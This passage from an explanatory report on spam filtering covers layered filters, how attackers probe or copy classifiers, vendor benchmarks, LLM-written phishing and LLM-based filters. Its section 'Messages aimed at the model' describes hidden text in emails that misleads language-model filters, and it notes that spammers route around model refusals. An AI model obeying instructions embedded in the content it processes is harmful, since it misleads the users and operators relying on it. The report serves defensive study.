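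3. **Content.** The service looks up the link in lists of known bad sites, and machine learning models examine the headers, text and web addresses. If the link seems suspicious, the service opens it in a sandbox, an isolated system where a malicious page can do no harm.
4. **After delivery.** If the message still reaches the inbox, the service can check the link again when the clerk clicks on it. It can also remove the message later if new evidence shows that it was phishing.

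The slowest checks usually run late, when few messages are left to check. The Google slides *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* likewise describe sandboxes as a supplement for when other scanners are not enough.

Gmail's linear classifier and neural network both contribute to the third kind of check. The linear classifier adds up fixed weights, as naive Bayes does. If "invoice" and "first message from this domain" each add 1 point, together they always add 2. A neural network can learn that either is harmless alone but the two together deserve 5 points. A linear classifier can do this only if its designers add the combination as a separate feature. It remains useful because it is fast and can store weights for a huge number of individual words and links.

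### Why layers help, and when they don't

If three layers each miss 10% of spam and their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three mediocre filters therefore block 99.9% of spam, and 1,000 messages in a million get through.

Now suppose that 5% of spam uses a disguise that defeats all three layers. Each layer can still miss 10% overall if it misses about 5.3% of the other spam. The share that gets through is then

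0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 50,100 messages in a million, fifty times as many as before, although no layer has become less accurate on its own. If every spammer adopts the disguise, all one million get through.

Shared weaknesses of this kind are common. If a spammer tricks a program that several layers use to extract text, all of those layers will process the wrong text, as with Gmail's repeated attachments. A stolen account with a long, honest history can pass both the connection and sender checks. Models that learn from the same users' votes will all learn from the same false votes.

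Some messages avoid the filtering layers entirely. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* (2026) describes attackers who used a Microsoft 365 feature meant to let printers and old software send mail to an organization's own users without authenticating. Proofpoint, a security company that competes with Microsoft, said it had seen such messages arrive without a score.

Layers can also increase false positives. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 0.1% of ham, and any one of them can block a message, together they wrongly block almost 0.3%. Designers can avoid this by combining the layers' scores before deciding, but then strong evidence from one layer may not be enough to block a spam message.

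### Limiting what a spammer can learn

Lowd and Meek had shown how much a spammer could learn from test messages. Bursztein advised providers to tell senders as little as possible, leaving out detailed error codes and confidence values. He also advised them to delay their responses, because the filter may have changed by the time the spammer gets an answer.

He also recommended limiting how many tests a spammer can run from one account or internet address. By itself, the limit costs the spammer little. At 20 tests per account per day, a spammer would need 155 accounts to run the 3,083 tests of Lowd and Meek's First-N search in one day. At Hearn's 2014 price of about ten cents per Gmail account, they would cost about $15.50. The 61,982 tests of the Best-N search would need about 3,100 accounts, costing about $310. The limit helps more by forcing the spammer to use many accounts for the same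 purpose, because the provider may notice and close them.

Bursztein thought the widespread use of limits was a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. Other underground services tested malicious files against every antivirus program, so their customers did not have to probe the programs themselves.

Spammers can always see whether a message reached the inbox of an account they control, but a provider can hide the reason. Hearn wrote that spam filters relied heavily on secrecy "because it works well". Spammers knew that Gmail scored links and sending addresses, but many other features were secret. A spammer cannot vary a feature without knowing that it matters. Cutwail's operators, by contrast, could run SpamAssassin on their own servers and see the result of every test.

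Secrecy also makes a filter harder for honest customers to understand. In July 2025 a Microsoft employee announced that administrators who submitted a message for review would get a language model's explanation of why Microsoft had classified it as spam, phishing, bulk mail or clean (soumyamishra, 2025). These explanations help administrators correct false positives. An attacker who gained access to an administrator's account might also learn from them if they are specific enough.

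### A commercial filter copied from its scores

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software weaknesses, describes a flaw that researchers demonstrated in Proofpoint Email Protection in 2019. The product revealed its spam scores in message headers. By collecting these scores, an attacker could train a copy of the classifier and use the copy to learn how to write messages that scored better.

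An attacker learns far more from a filter's numerical score than from its verdict of spam or not spam. Suppose a linear filter gives a message 4.0 points, and 3.2 after the attacker adds the word "meeting". The attacker now knows that the word's weight is −0.8. The verdicts alone would show at most whether the word had changed the result. If the filter uses 10,000 words, the attacker can work out every weight from 10,001 well-chosen scores and so copy the filter. Attackers can copy a more complicated filter only approximately, but they can test the copy any number of times without the provider noticing.

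Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the copied number was an intermediate score that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient. Outsiders could see the scores when a customer's mail server returned undeliverable messages with the score headers still attached. Customers could prevent this by rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses before accepting it, or by removing the scores.

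These factors limit the damage, but the copy could still have been useful. A spammer can use an intermediate score to learn which changes make a message look less like spam, and some of that knowledge may outlast many five-minute updates. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint reported that spammers had used the method.

### What many mailboxes reveal

A large provider receives thousands of copies of a new spam within seconds and can use the first ones to classify the rest, while a personal filter has to classify its one copy alone. When Microsoft's system finds a suspicious attachment, it holds the whole campaign while it runs the file in a sandbox. If the file is malicious, the system blocks the campaign and bans the file for every customer.

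This advantage depends on speed. If a spammer sends a million copies at an even rate over ten minutes, a filter that takes three minutes to recognize them delivers 300,000, while one that takes ten seconds delivers about 17,000. Hearn warned that a provider whose reputation scores took three minutes to settle would be "outrun".

He also argued that central filtering would be very hard to combine with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages. Each user's program could decrypt the mail and report its features to a central service, but those reports would reveal whom people wrote to and what links they received. Spammers could also report good mail that never existed, whereas in ordinary webmail they at least have to send a message before they can vote that it is good.

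Users lost the protection of a filter trained on their own vocabulary. A shared classifier gives a word such as Graham's "Lisp" the same weight for programmers and estate agents, and a spammer can learn that weight from any account on the service.

Providers later restored some personal evidence in another form. Google's 2015 filter could allow for one person wanting a newsletter that another did not. Microsoft's record of each user's contacts is also personal, and is harder to guess than a list of common words. The record gives no protection when an attacker takes over a contact's account.

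A central filter can also fail for many people at once. On 24 January 2026 a temporary error in one part of Gmail, not an attack, caused other systems to repeat their requests so often that they overloaded the spam checks. The incident lasted 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). Gmail delivered many messages with a banner warning that it had not scanned them, and some messages arrived up to ten minutes late. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reported that warnings appeared even on mail from known and trusted senders. Engineers restored the filter by adding capacity, limiting the repeated requests, and temporarily switching off one kind of message analysis.

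### Language models as another layer

In 2024 Microsoft announced that it was using language models to block 140,000 fraudulent business messages a day, such as fake payment requests. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* (Cohen, 2025) described a similar model for phishing, in use since April 2025. This model blocked a million messages a day with a stated accuracy of over 99.99%.

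That accuracy figure is hard to interpret without more detail. If one message in 10,000 is phishing, a filter that labels every message legitimate is also 99.99% accurate. Cohen wrote that the model analysed messages classified as phishing, so the figure may cover only mail that other layers had already flagged.

In Google's announcement, *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) said that a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before. Google had claimed since at least 2019 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, which would leave less than 0.1% still to block. The 20% must therefore refer to a smaller category or to one component, as Google's 38% figure for RETVec did.

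Google and Microsoft also use language models to process users' reports. Google's model reviewed 1,000 times as many reports each day as before. Microsoft (2026) said that an automated grading system introduced in November 2025 had reduced its reliance on manual review and that the system's verdicts helped both people and models learn. This makes corrections faster, but it may create another shared weakness. A user's report is valuable partly because it comes from outside the filter. If the model that grades the report misclassifies the message in the same way as the model that delivered it, the error will remain.

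### How much spam gets through

In 2015 Google said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. It later quoted the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocked, which Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, and Wen all gave as more than 99.9%. The share of spam blocked and the share of the inbox that is spam can differ widely. If someone is sent 1,000 spams and 100 legitimate messages, a filter that blocks 99.9% of spam lets one through, and that one makes up about 1% of the inbox.

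The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Kumaran reported in 2019 that new models blocked an additional 100 million spams a day, including image spam, hidden content, and small amounts of spam from new domains mixed with legitimate traffic. He said these came from the less than 0.1% of spam that had been getting through, which would mean Gmail was receiving at least 100 billion spams a day. But his figure for 2023 was nearly 15 billion blocked messages a day, and 0.1% of 15 billion is only 15 million. Google may have counted differently in the two announcements, or other layers might have caught many of the 100 million.

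A provider knows how many messages it blocked, but it learns about missed spam mainly from users' reports and later checks. If it receives 10 billion spam messages and misses 10 million, but users report only one million of those, its block rate appears to be 99.99% when it is actually 99.9%. Wen also cited a 35% fall in reported scams during the first month of the 2024 holiday season. Reports could have fallen because filtering improved or because fewer people recognized the scams.

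Running two filters on the same mail gives a rough estimate of how much spam both missed. Suppose one catches 9,800 spams, the other catches 9,700, and 9,600 of these are the same messages. Together they have found 9,900. The second filter caught 9,600 of the first filter's 9,800, or about 98%. If it caught the same share of all spam, the total is about 9,902, and only two messages escaped both. This assumes the filters' errors are independent. If another 500 spams used a disguise that defeated both filters, none of the counts would change, and the estimate would still be two.

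Independent testers avoid some of these problems by choosing the messages themselves. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), published in December, the security company Bitdefender's filter caught 99.992% of spam with no false positives. It caught 99.979% in Virus Bulletin's March 2026 test and 99.982% in the June 2026 test. But a filter from the company Coro caught 99.758% in December and 92.759% in March, so the share of spam it missed rose thirtyfold. These results don't cover the largest services, because Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were not among the vendors in AMTSO's *Virus Bulletin VBSpam Q1 2026* (2026), a register of the products tested.

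Google and Microsoft did appear in tests by another company, SE Labs, and scored much lower. Its *Email Security Services* (2023) gave Microsoft 84% and Google 50% for "total accuracy", a points score that covers both threats and legitimate mail. *Email Security Services Protection* (2024) found that Google's business service detected 63% of the threats but protected users against only 26%. These results are consistent with a block rate of 99.9%. If skilled attacks make up 0.05% of unwanted mail and 74% of them succeed, a service that stops everything else still blocks 99.96% of the total.

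SE Labs' tests also show that strict settings can misclassify legitimate mail. Microsoft (2022) reported that its filter blocked 97% of threats in one such test but correctly identified only 73% of the legitimate mail. Microsoft attributed the lower figure to the test's focus on executives' accounts, for which it had chosen stronger protection.

Microsoft and Proofpoint reach opposite conclusions about Microsoft's filter partly because they measure at different points. Microsoft found that, from February to April 2026, its filter missed 59% fewer serious threats than the best competing gateway, a product that filters mail before it reaches the mailbox provider. It also found that products running after its own filter increased the share of malicious mail caught by an average of only 0.13%. Across 696 customer trials, Proofpoint found that a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got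 past Microsoft. Proofpoint objected that Microsoft cannot count threats that a gateway has already removed, but Proofpoint's own comparison of vendors includes only threats that Proofpoint detected.

Benchmark results also depend on how a missed threat is defined. Microsoft's 2026 benchmark counted a threat as missed if the gateway had not detected it before delivery, whereas an earlier Microsoft benchmark also considered whether the product removed the message shortly afterwards. Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) began an independent comparison in May 2026, using only mail that Microsoft's basic filter had let through. The comparison measures what other products add to that filter, but not how they compare with the full version of Defender.

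All these rates depend on knowing which messages are spam. In *Shades of Gray*, Isacenkova and Balzarotti studied about 11 million messages sent to companies' mail servers in 2011 and 2012, and found that the filters could not classify 29.4% of them as spam or legitimate. Many of these were newsletters, notifications and marketing offers. Users looked through five or six such messages a day and approved an average of one or two. In Microsoft's 2026 benchmark, add-on products helped most with this kind of mail, improving the filtering of promotional and bulk messages by 16.85%. Virus Bulletin reports false positives on newsletters separately from its main false positive rate.

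## Spam and phishing written by language models, 2022 to 2026

In 2005 Lowd and Meek expected that spammers could use a language model to build sentences from good words. Early automatic rewriting was crude. The 2007 synonym program, for example, replaced "go" with "locomote". Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, rewrite messages far better. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could produce many fluent versions of a message at almost no cost.

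Filters had learned clues such as odd spellings and repeated message bodies, but a spammer with a language model can avoid misspellings and send hundreds of different bodies. Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues compared the words in different kinds of mail and found that generated phishing resembled legitimate mail more than older phishing did (*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, 2026).

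Varied copies can also make users' reports less useful. In the earlier example of a filter that rates its reporters, twelve reports from trusted users were enough to block a campaign. If a spammer sends 100 versions, and the provider's signatures treat each as a separate campaign, twelve reports spread among them won't block any of them. The provider must then group the messages by something they share, such as the domain in their links.

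### Old spam rewritten for SpamAssassin

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin with its default settings. They did not describe training its Bayesian component, so the results may mostly reflect SpamAssassin's hand-written rules. The spam came from SpamAssassin's public collection and was almost 20 years old.

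The researchers prepared two sets of messages. One kept the original headers, with the addresses anonymized and the date changed, while the other kept only basic headers such as the sender, recipient, subject and date. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote the bodies of messages that SpamAssassin had caught.

| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam sent before rewriting | 2,361 | 2,091 |
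| Missed before rewriting | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91.0%) |
| Caught messages rewritten and sent again | 1,135 | 137 |
| Missed after rewriting | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |

The 73.7% figure covers only 137 messages. Without most of the headers, SpamAssassin missed 1,902 spams before any rewriting, and rewriting got another 101 past it. With the headers in place, it still caught nine in ten of the rewritten messages. Rewriting whole passages worked better than replacing suspicious words one at a time, which got only 6 of 1,457 messages through with the original headers and none of 189 with minimal ones.

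The model refused 19% of the requests in one set and 24% in the other. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, refused nearly 95% of the same requests. Refusals make misuse harder, but a spammer can switch to a less restricted model, as Josten and Weis in effect did by using GPT-3.5.

Rewriting a message cost about 0.17 cents, so 100 versions of a sales pitch would cost 17 cents, but a separate version for each of a million recipients would cost $1,700. Storm's pharmacy spam would have earned only about $3 in commission per million messages. At 2024 prices, a mass advertiser therefore had good reason to write a limited number of versions and send each to many people, though cheaper models would change this calculation.

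### Gmail and Proofpoint against rewritten phishing

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, ran a larger test that also included commercial filters. They took 600 phishing and 600 legitimate messages from a public collection and had GPT-4o rewrite the subjects and bodies of the phishing messages, once from instructions alone and once with three finished examples added. They trained the three simpler classifiers on other messages from the same collection, none of them rewritten. The table shows each filter's accuracy on phishing and legitimate mail combined.

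| Filter | Original phishing | Rewritten | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 96.8% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Proofpoint | 96.2% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 93.8% | 89.8% | 81.4% |
| Logistic regression | 93.6% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Support vector machine | 91.4% | 89.6% | 80.3% |

Accuracy understates the effect because half the messages were legitimate and did not change. The published counts imply that Gmail missed 11 of the 600 original phishing messages, 41 after the first kind of rewriting and 117 after the second. Examples made less difference on another collection, mainly fraudulent offers of large sums of money, where Gmail's accuracy fell from 97.9% to about 92% with either kind of rewriting.

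The test did not reproduce a real attack on Gmail, because Afane and colleagues sent the messages to test accounts themselves and Gmail could not check the servers and domains that the original attackers had used. Gmail also classified 27 of the 600 legitimate messages (4.5%) as spam, a far higher rate than Google had claimed for ordinary inboxes, so the test mail was evidently unlike what Gmail's users normally receive.

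The original phishing messages had also been public for years, so the commercial filters may already have learned their wording. Afane and colleagues did not have people rewrite the same messages for comparison. Some of the decline may therefore come from new wording of any kind.

### Different models and different detectors

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, tested ten detectors exactly as their developers had released them. Five came from academic research and five from industry, including SpamAssassin and another free filter, Rspamd. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

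MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of phishing messages caught, TN the number of legitimate messages delivered, FP the number of legitimate messages blocked and FN the number of phishing messages missed. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. A detector that catches 90 of 100 phishing messages and blocks 5 of 100 legitimate ones scores 0.85.

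Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on generated mail than on mail written by people. SecureNet had the highest score on human-written mail, 0.78, and scored 0.53 on generated mail. But the two kinds of mail came from different collections, and Chen and colleagues warned that the comparison could not separate the effect of machine authorship from other differences between the collections.

Two further comparisons were more closely controlled. One used the same 1,600 phishing messages but varied how they were rewritten. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms and 0.46 when a model rewrote the text more freely. SpamAssassin did better against free rewriting, scoring 0.42, compared with 0.23 against synonym replacement. In the other comparison, different language models wrote phishing messages from the same instructions. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the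 messages written by a DeepSeek model, while a detector based on decision trees caught 87.8%. A filter's results against one language model are therefore a poor guide to its results against another.

Chen and colleagues also looked for wording that might explain why detectors disagreed. They took phishing messages that SecureNet had caught and compared those missed by another detector, PhishingV3, with those it also caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages PhishingV3 missed, depending on which model wrote them. Requests to log in or supply information were also less common, while a conversational style made almost no difference.

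Legitimate senders use language models too, which makes style even less useful as evidence. Chen and colleagues scored messages for combinations of persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority and friendliness. In human-written mail, all 21 combinations were stronger in phishing than in legitimate messages. In generated mail, only two were stronger in phishing, by tiny margins, and twelve were slightly stronger in legitimate messages.

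### How much real spam is machine-written?

The best public estimate comes from Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. They examined hundreds of thousands of malicious messages detected by Barracuda, an email security company and partner in the research. They estimated that by April 2025 language models had generated at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which an attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

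Researchers usually cannot tell for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a message. Hao and colleagues therefore used spam sent before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written, as a reference. They ran three programs designed to detect generated text, and calibrated them on this older spam and on messages they had generated themselves.

A simple calculation shows why calibration matters. If a program wrongly flags a share f of human-written mail and correctly flags a share t of generated mail, then

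generated share = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

If the program flags 1% of the old mail, 80% of the known generated mail and 41% of this month's spam, the estimated share of generated spam is (0.41 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 51%. But human writing may have changed since 2022, for instance because more people use grammar checkers. If the program now wrongly flags 10% of human-written mail, the true share is only about 44%. If instead newer models are harder to recognize and the program flags only 60% of their text, the true share is about 68%. Hao and colleagues used their most precise method and described their estimates as conservative, but the uncertainty about how writing has changed remains.

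Most recipients in the sample were in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The sample also contained only messages that Barracuda had detected. If generated spam evades detection more often than other spam, its true share is higher than the estimate. The study shows that spammers use language models widely, but a sample of detected spam cannot show whether this gets more spam delivered.

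The generated messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda compared to marketers testing different wordings. Hao said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and remove mistakes. The text of the messages cannot establish an intent to evade filters, since a sender with weak English might want the same corrections without thinking about filters.

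Vendors have published higher numbers, including an industry report, cited by Chen and colleagues, that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. That figure covers a different kind of mail, and "signs of AI use" is a vaguer measure than an estimate calibrated on messages sent before ChatGPT's release.

### Mail written for one person

Language models may matter more for targeted phishing than for mass advertising. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) said attackers used to choose between cheap, ineffective mass mail and expensive, effective personal messages. Automation makes the personal messages cheaper.

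*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested phishing messages on 7,700 participants. Messages that a model had tailored with public information about each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The difference was similar whether people or models had written the generic messages, which suggests that personal information mattered more than fluent prose.

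*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a smaller experiment with a different result for model-written mail. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked links in messages written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing and 69% to 79% for messages that people had designed with a specialized method. The experiment had only 112 participants, divided among four groups, so its estimates are much less certain.

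Phishing can work much better when the messages use information from inside the target organization. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), as summarized by Eskandarian and colleagues, reports an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff. Model-written messages worked about as well as those written by people. When the messages used internal information, 9.76% of recipients entered their login details, compared with 0.21% when they used only external information. An attacker who takes over an employee's account gains both internal information and a sender address that colleagues and filters trust.

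These experiments measured how recipients responded and did not measure what filters blocked, but they show why a provider cannot rely on seeing thousands of copies of the same message. A tailored message may go to only one recipient, and the next may share little of its wording.

### Training filters on generated mail

The simplest defence is to train filters on phishing written by language models. Afane and colleagues used GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite phishing messages, then trained filters on both the originals and the rewrites. Accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 10.9 percentage points for logistic regression, 10.4 for naive Bayes and 12.9 for a support vector machine, which reached 94.4%.

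However, this test included only phishing messages, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result does not show how much legitimate mail the retrained filters would block. A filter that learns to treat polished writing as a sign of phishing may also block legitimate mail that people have corrected with a language model.

The benefit of training a filter on model-written text depends on whether later attacks resemble the training examples. Lowd and Meek found the same limit when they retrained filters on padded spam. Chen and colleagues' controlled comparisons suggest that training on text from one model may give little protection against text from another.

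*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites an experiment by Pajola and colleagues in which older kinds of classifier, trained on old mail, lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on mail written by a language model. The model had written both the phishing and the legitimate messages, so part of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar legitimate mail.

Eskandarian and colleagues trained on a mix of human-written and generated mail. They first trained MobileBERT, a compact language model, and then used it to teach an even smaller network with 4.5 million parameters. On mixed mail, the small network scored within 1 to 2.5 points of larger models on a measure that combines precision and recall. It was also 80% to 95% faster and 95% to 99% smaller than those models, which makes it practical to run on a mail server or a user's device, where messages can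 stay private.

### Language models as filters

Researchers have also asked language models to classify mail, since a model can judge what the sender wants the recipient to do even if the wording is new. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the results depended heavily on the question. Anthropic's Claude identified the malicious purpose of only one of four GPT-written phishing messages when researchers asked what each message was for, but it identified all four when they asked how suspicious the messages were.

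Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, tested how well four models detected phishing in 100 messages, giving them only the subject and body. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 97% accurate, Claude 3.5 Haiku 96% and Microsoft's Phi-4 90%, but a small Qwen model was only 44% accurate. In a later test, GPT-4o mini also sorted phishing messages by their immediate aim, such as getting the recipient to follow a link, open an attachment or call a number, and chose the right category for 86% of them.

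Such scores can be inflated by what a model learned in training. Eilertsen and colleagues noticed that some models identified messages as Enron mail from references to the company or its products. They removed those messages because a model could classify them by their source instead of their purpose. Old phishing messages are also public, so a model's training data may include them.

Toth and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 3,300 real messages and six variants of each written by a language model, for a total of 23,100 messages labelled phishing, spam or legitimate. They tested Qwen-2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without information about the sender, links and attachments. The table lists some of the errors and the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most messages of a given kind and rarely mislabels others as that kind.

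| | Qwen: text only | Qwen: with sender and links | Gemini: text only | Gemini: with sender and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing labelled legitimate | 1,190 | 882 | 33 | 13 |
| F1 for phishing | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| F1 for spam | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Share of spam found | 25.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 24.7% |

Gemini missed much less phishing than Qwen but mislabelled more legitimate mail as phishing. Given only the text, it made this mistake on 398 legitimate messages, compared with 29 for Qwen. Adding sender and link information reduced Gemini's false alarms to 215.

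Both models failed to recognize most ordinary spam, usually calling it legitimate. An unwanted advertisement may be honest, and its text does not show whether the recipient asked for it. The extra information made this worse, perhaps partly because the collection allowed real company domains in generated spam and legitimate mail but only deceptive ones in generated phishing. The domains were therefore unusually good evidence of phishing, and could make spam look legitimate.

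At least one message had been wrongly labeled as phishing. Given the sender and link information, Gemini classified every version of it as legitimate. The researchers investigated this apparent error and found that the original was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

A language model's answers can also serve as input to a simpler classifier. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a system by Nahmias and colleagues that queries several language models about the persuasive techniques in a message and classifies the message by their answers. Its training data contained only older phishing and legitimate mail, yet it achieved an F1 score of 0.91 in a test with 333 generated messages aimed at particular people. This is some evidence that a filter can detect newly worded phishing by judging a message's persuasion and purpose. However, the system needed very large models,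 and Eskandarian and colleagues questioned whether it would do as well on attacks written by people.

Language models used as spam filters can lose accuracy when another model rewrites the phishing messages. In one test by Afane and colleagues, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% for GPT-4 and from 96.8% to 82.6% for Google's Gemini 1.5. Both models are now old, but *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) noted that researchers had done little work on how well such filters withstand deliberate attacks.

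Cost and privacy also limit the use of language models to filter mail. Eilertsen and colleagues' six experiments took about 70 minutes with a test set of only 100 messages. They considered commercial models too expensive to run on large volumes of mail, and warned that sending private messages to an outside company might conflict with good privacy practice. A provider can limit the cost by running the model last, as with other slow checks.

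### Messages aimed at the model

Unlike a Bayesian filter, a language model that processes mail may treat part of a message as an instruction, because it receives both its operator's instructions and the message as text. A sender can exploit this by including text meant for the model, sometimes hidden from the human reader, which might cause a filter to mislabel the message. The risk is greater for an assistant that can also send replies, open files or follow links.

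In Cisco Talos's 2025 demonstration, hidden text alone changed GPT-4o mini's label. Removing such text first helps, but visible text can also mislead a model. Limiting what an assistant may do without the user's approval reduces the harm when a model is misled.

The operator's instructions can also create weaknesses. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested how these instructions affected language models that handled email without supervision. Some models failed on more than 97% of phishing messages when given valid instructions that the researchers had optimized to expose failures. People fail about 9% to 20% of the time in simulated phishing exercises. The result shows that a model's score under one set of instructions may not hold under another. It does not describe a typical assistant, because it comes from the worst instructions the researchers found.

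### How much sender and link evidence limits the gain

Some researchers conclude that content filters are very vulnerable to generated text. Afane and colleagues' results support this most strongly for naive Bayes and similar classifiers trained on old mail. These filters rely on words that a language model can easily replace, and retraining may help only until spammers use another model or style.

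Even when a language model rewrites the text, most advertising and phishing still needs a link, a phone number or a reply address, and mass mail still needs machines or accounts to send it. Josten and Weis had the model keep every link, and SpamAssassin still caught most of the rewritten spam when the original headers were present. In Toth and colleagues' test, information about senders and links reduced the number of phishing messages that both models mistook for legitimate mail.

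This evidence protects recipients best against mass campaigns, because a provider can still group differently worded messages by the domain they link to. Language models have made it much easier for spammers to vary their wording, but not to build a good sending reputation.

Targeted fraud is harder to stop this way. A request for payment from a stolen account may contain no link, pass every authentication check and go to only one person. The main evidence may be the wording and records of whom the account's owner normally writes to and what they ask for. Hao and colleagues found less machine-written text in business email compromise than in ordinary spam, so attackers had adopted language models more slowly where better writing might help them most.

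None of these experiments sent original and rewritten messages to a large mail service through matched sets of new domains, servers and accounts. Such a test would show how many more messages reach inboxes because of the rewriting alone.

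## What the spam contest predicted for malware, fraud and abuse detectors

Email filters are not the only classifiers that work against people who adapt. Antivirus programs classify files, banks classify payments, and social networks classify accounts and posts, and in each case somebody profits when the classifier is wrong. If spammers behaved as they did because of that situation, and not because of anything special about email, five things should also happen elsewhere:

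1. Attackers add harmless features to harmful items.
2. Attackers who can see a detector's verdicts use them to search for a way past it.
3. Attackers tamper with training data and user reports.
4. Detectors that learn about new attacks quickly do better than slow ones.
5. Features that are expensive to fake stay useful for longer than cheap ones.

These are predictions made in hindsight. Well-known cases can show that a pattern recurs outside email, but not how often.

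### Padding malware with text from a game

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported that it had bypassed CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files. Its researchers found that the product seemed to favour files associated with a certain video game. They copied strings of text from the game and appended them to malicious files, without changing the malicious code. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reported that Cylance then missed almost 90% of 384 malware samples, including all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official notice of the flaw, gave a success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. It concluded that an attacker would need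 little effort at either rate.

This is a good-word attack on files. It is even easier than the original in one respect, because nobody reads the padding. A spammer has to hide innocent words or risk putting off customers, while text at the end of a program file need never affect what the program does. The method was at least 15 years old when Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, called the bypass a "world-first", as far as he knew, among attacks on a security company's machine learning. His comment appeared in a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

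Cylance denied that the bypass was universal, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, and released a fix three days after the disclosure. The fix checked for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Lowd and Meek had likewise tried to stop their spam filter from relying on a few very strong words, which made attacks harder but did not prevent them. CERT Coordination Center expected a similar result for Cylance, because the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room to evade detection, although it knew of no public evidence on how far the structure of program files limits the changes attackers can make.

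### Unlimited tests on the attacker's own computer

Skylight chose Cylance partly because the product was publicly available, SecurityWeek reported, and Skylight's researchers reverse-engineered the detection engine. Gmail can limit how much spammers test its filter, but a company that installs its detector on customers' computers loses most of this control. At one test per second, a single computer could run the 61,982 tests of Lowd and Meek's Best-N search in about 17 hours without the vendor knowing.

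Criminals search for undetected versions of their files. Bursztein described underground sellers who disguised malicious documents automatically and offered a warranty that antivirus programs would not detect them. To stay in business, such sellers must be able to test their work. They are more like the Cutwail botnet's operators, who ran their own copy of SpamAssassin, than like a spammer probing Gmail.

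A social network can hide more from attackers than an email provider can, because it controls what both the sender and the recipient see. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) explains that a suspected phisher could still see their own phishing messages after Facebook had hidden them from everyone else. The attacker might then keep sending for some time before noticing. They could find out by checking a second account on the receiving end, but they would need to obtain that account, which would take some effort.

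### Teaching a detector the wrong signature

The clearest early examples of poisoning outside email involve worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another across a network. Around 2005, researchers built systems, including Polygraph, that collected suspicious network traffic and learned a signature, a set of byte strings for recognizing a worm. In 2006, two groups showed how a worm could mislead Polygraph.

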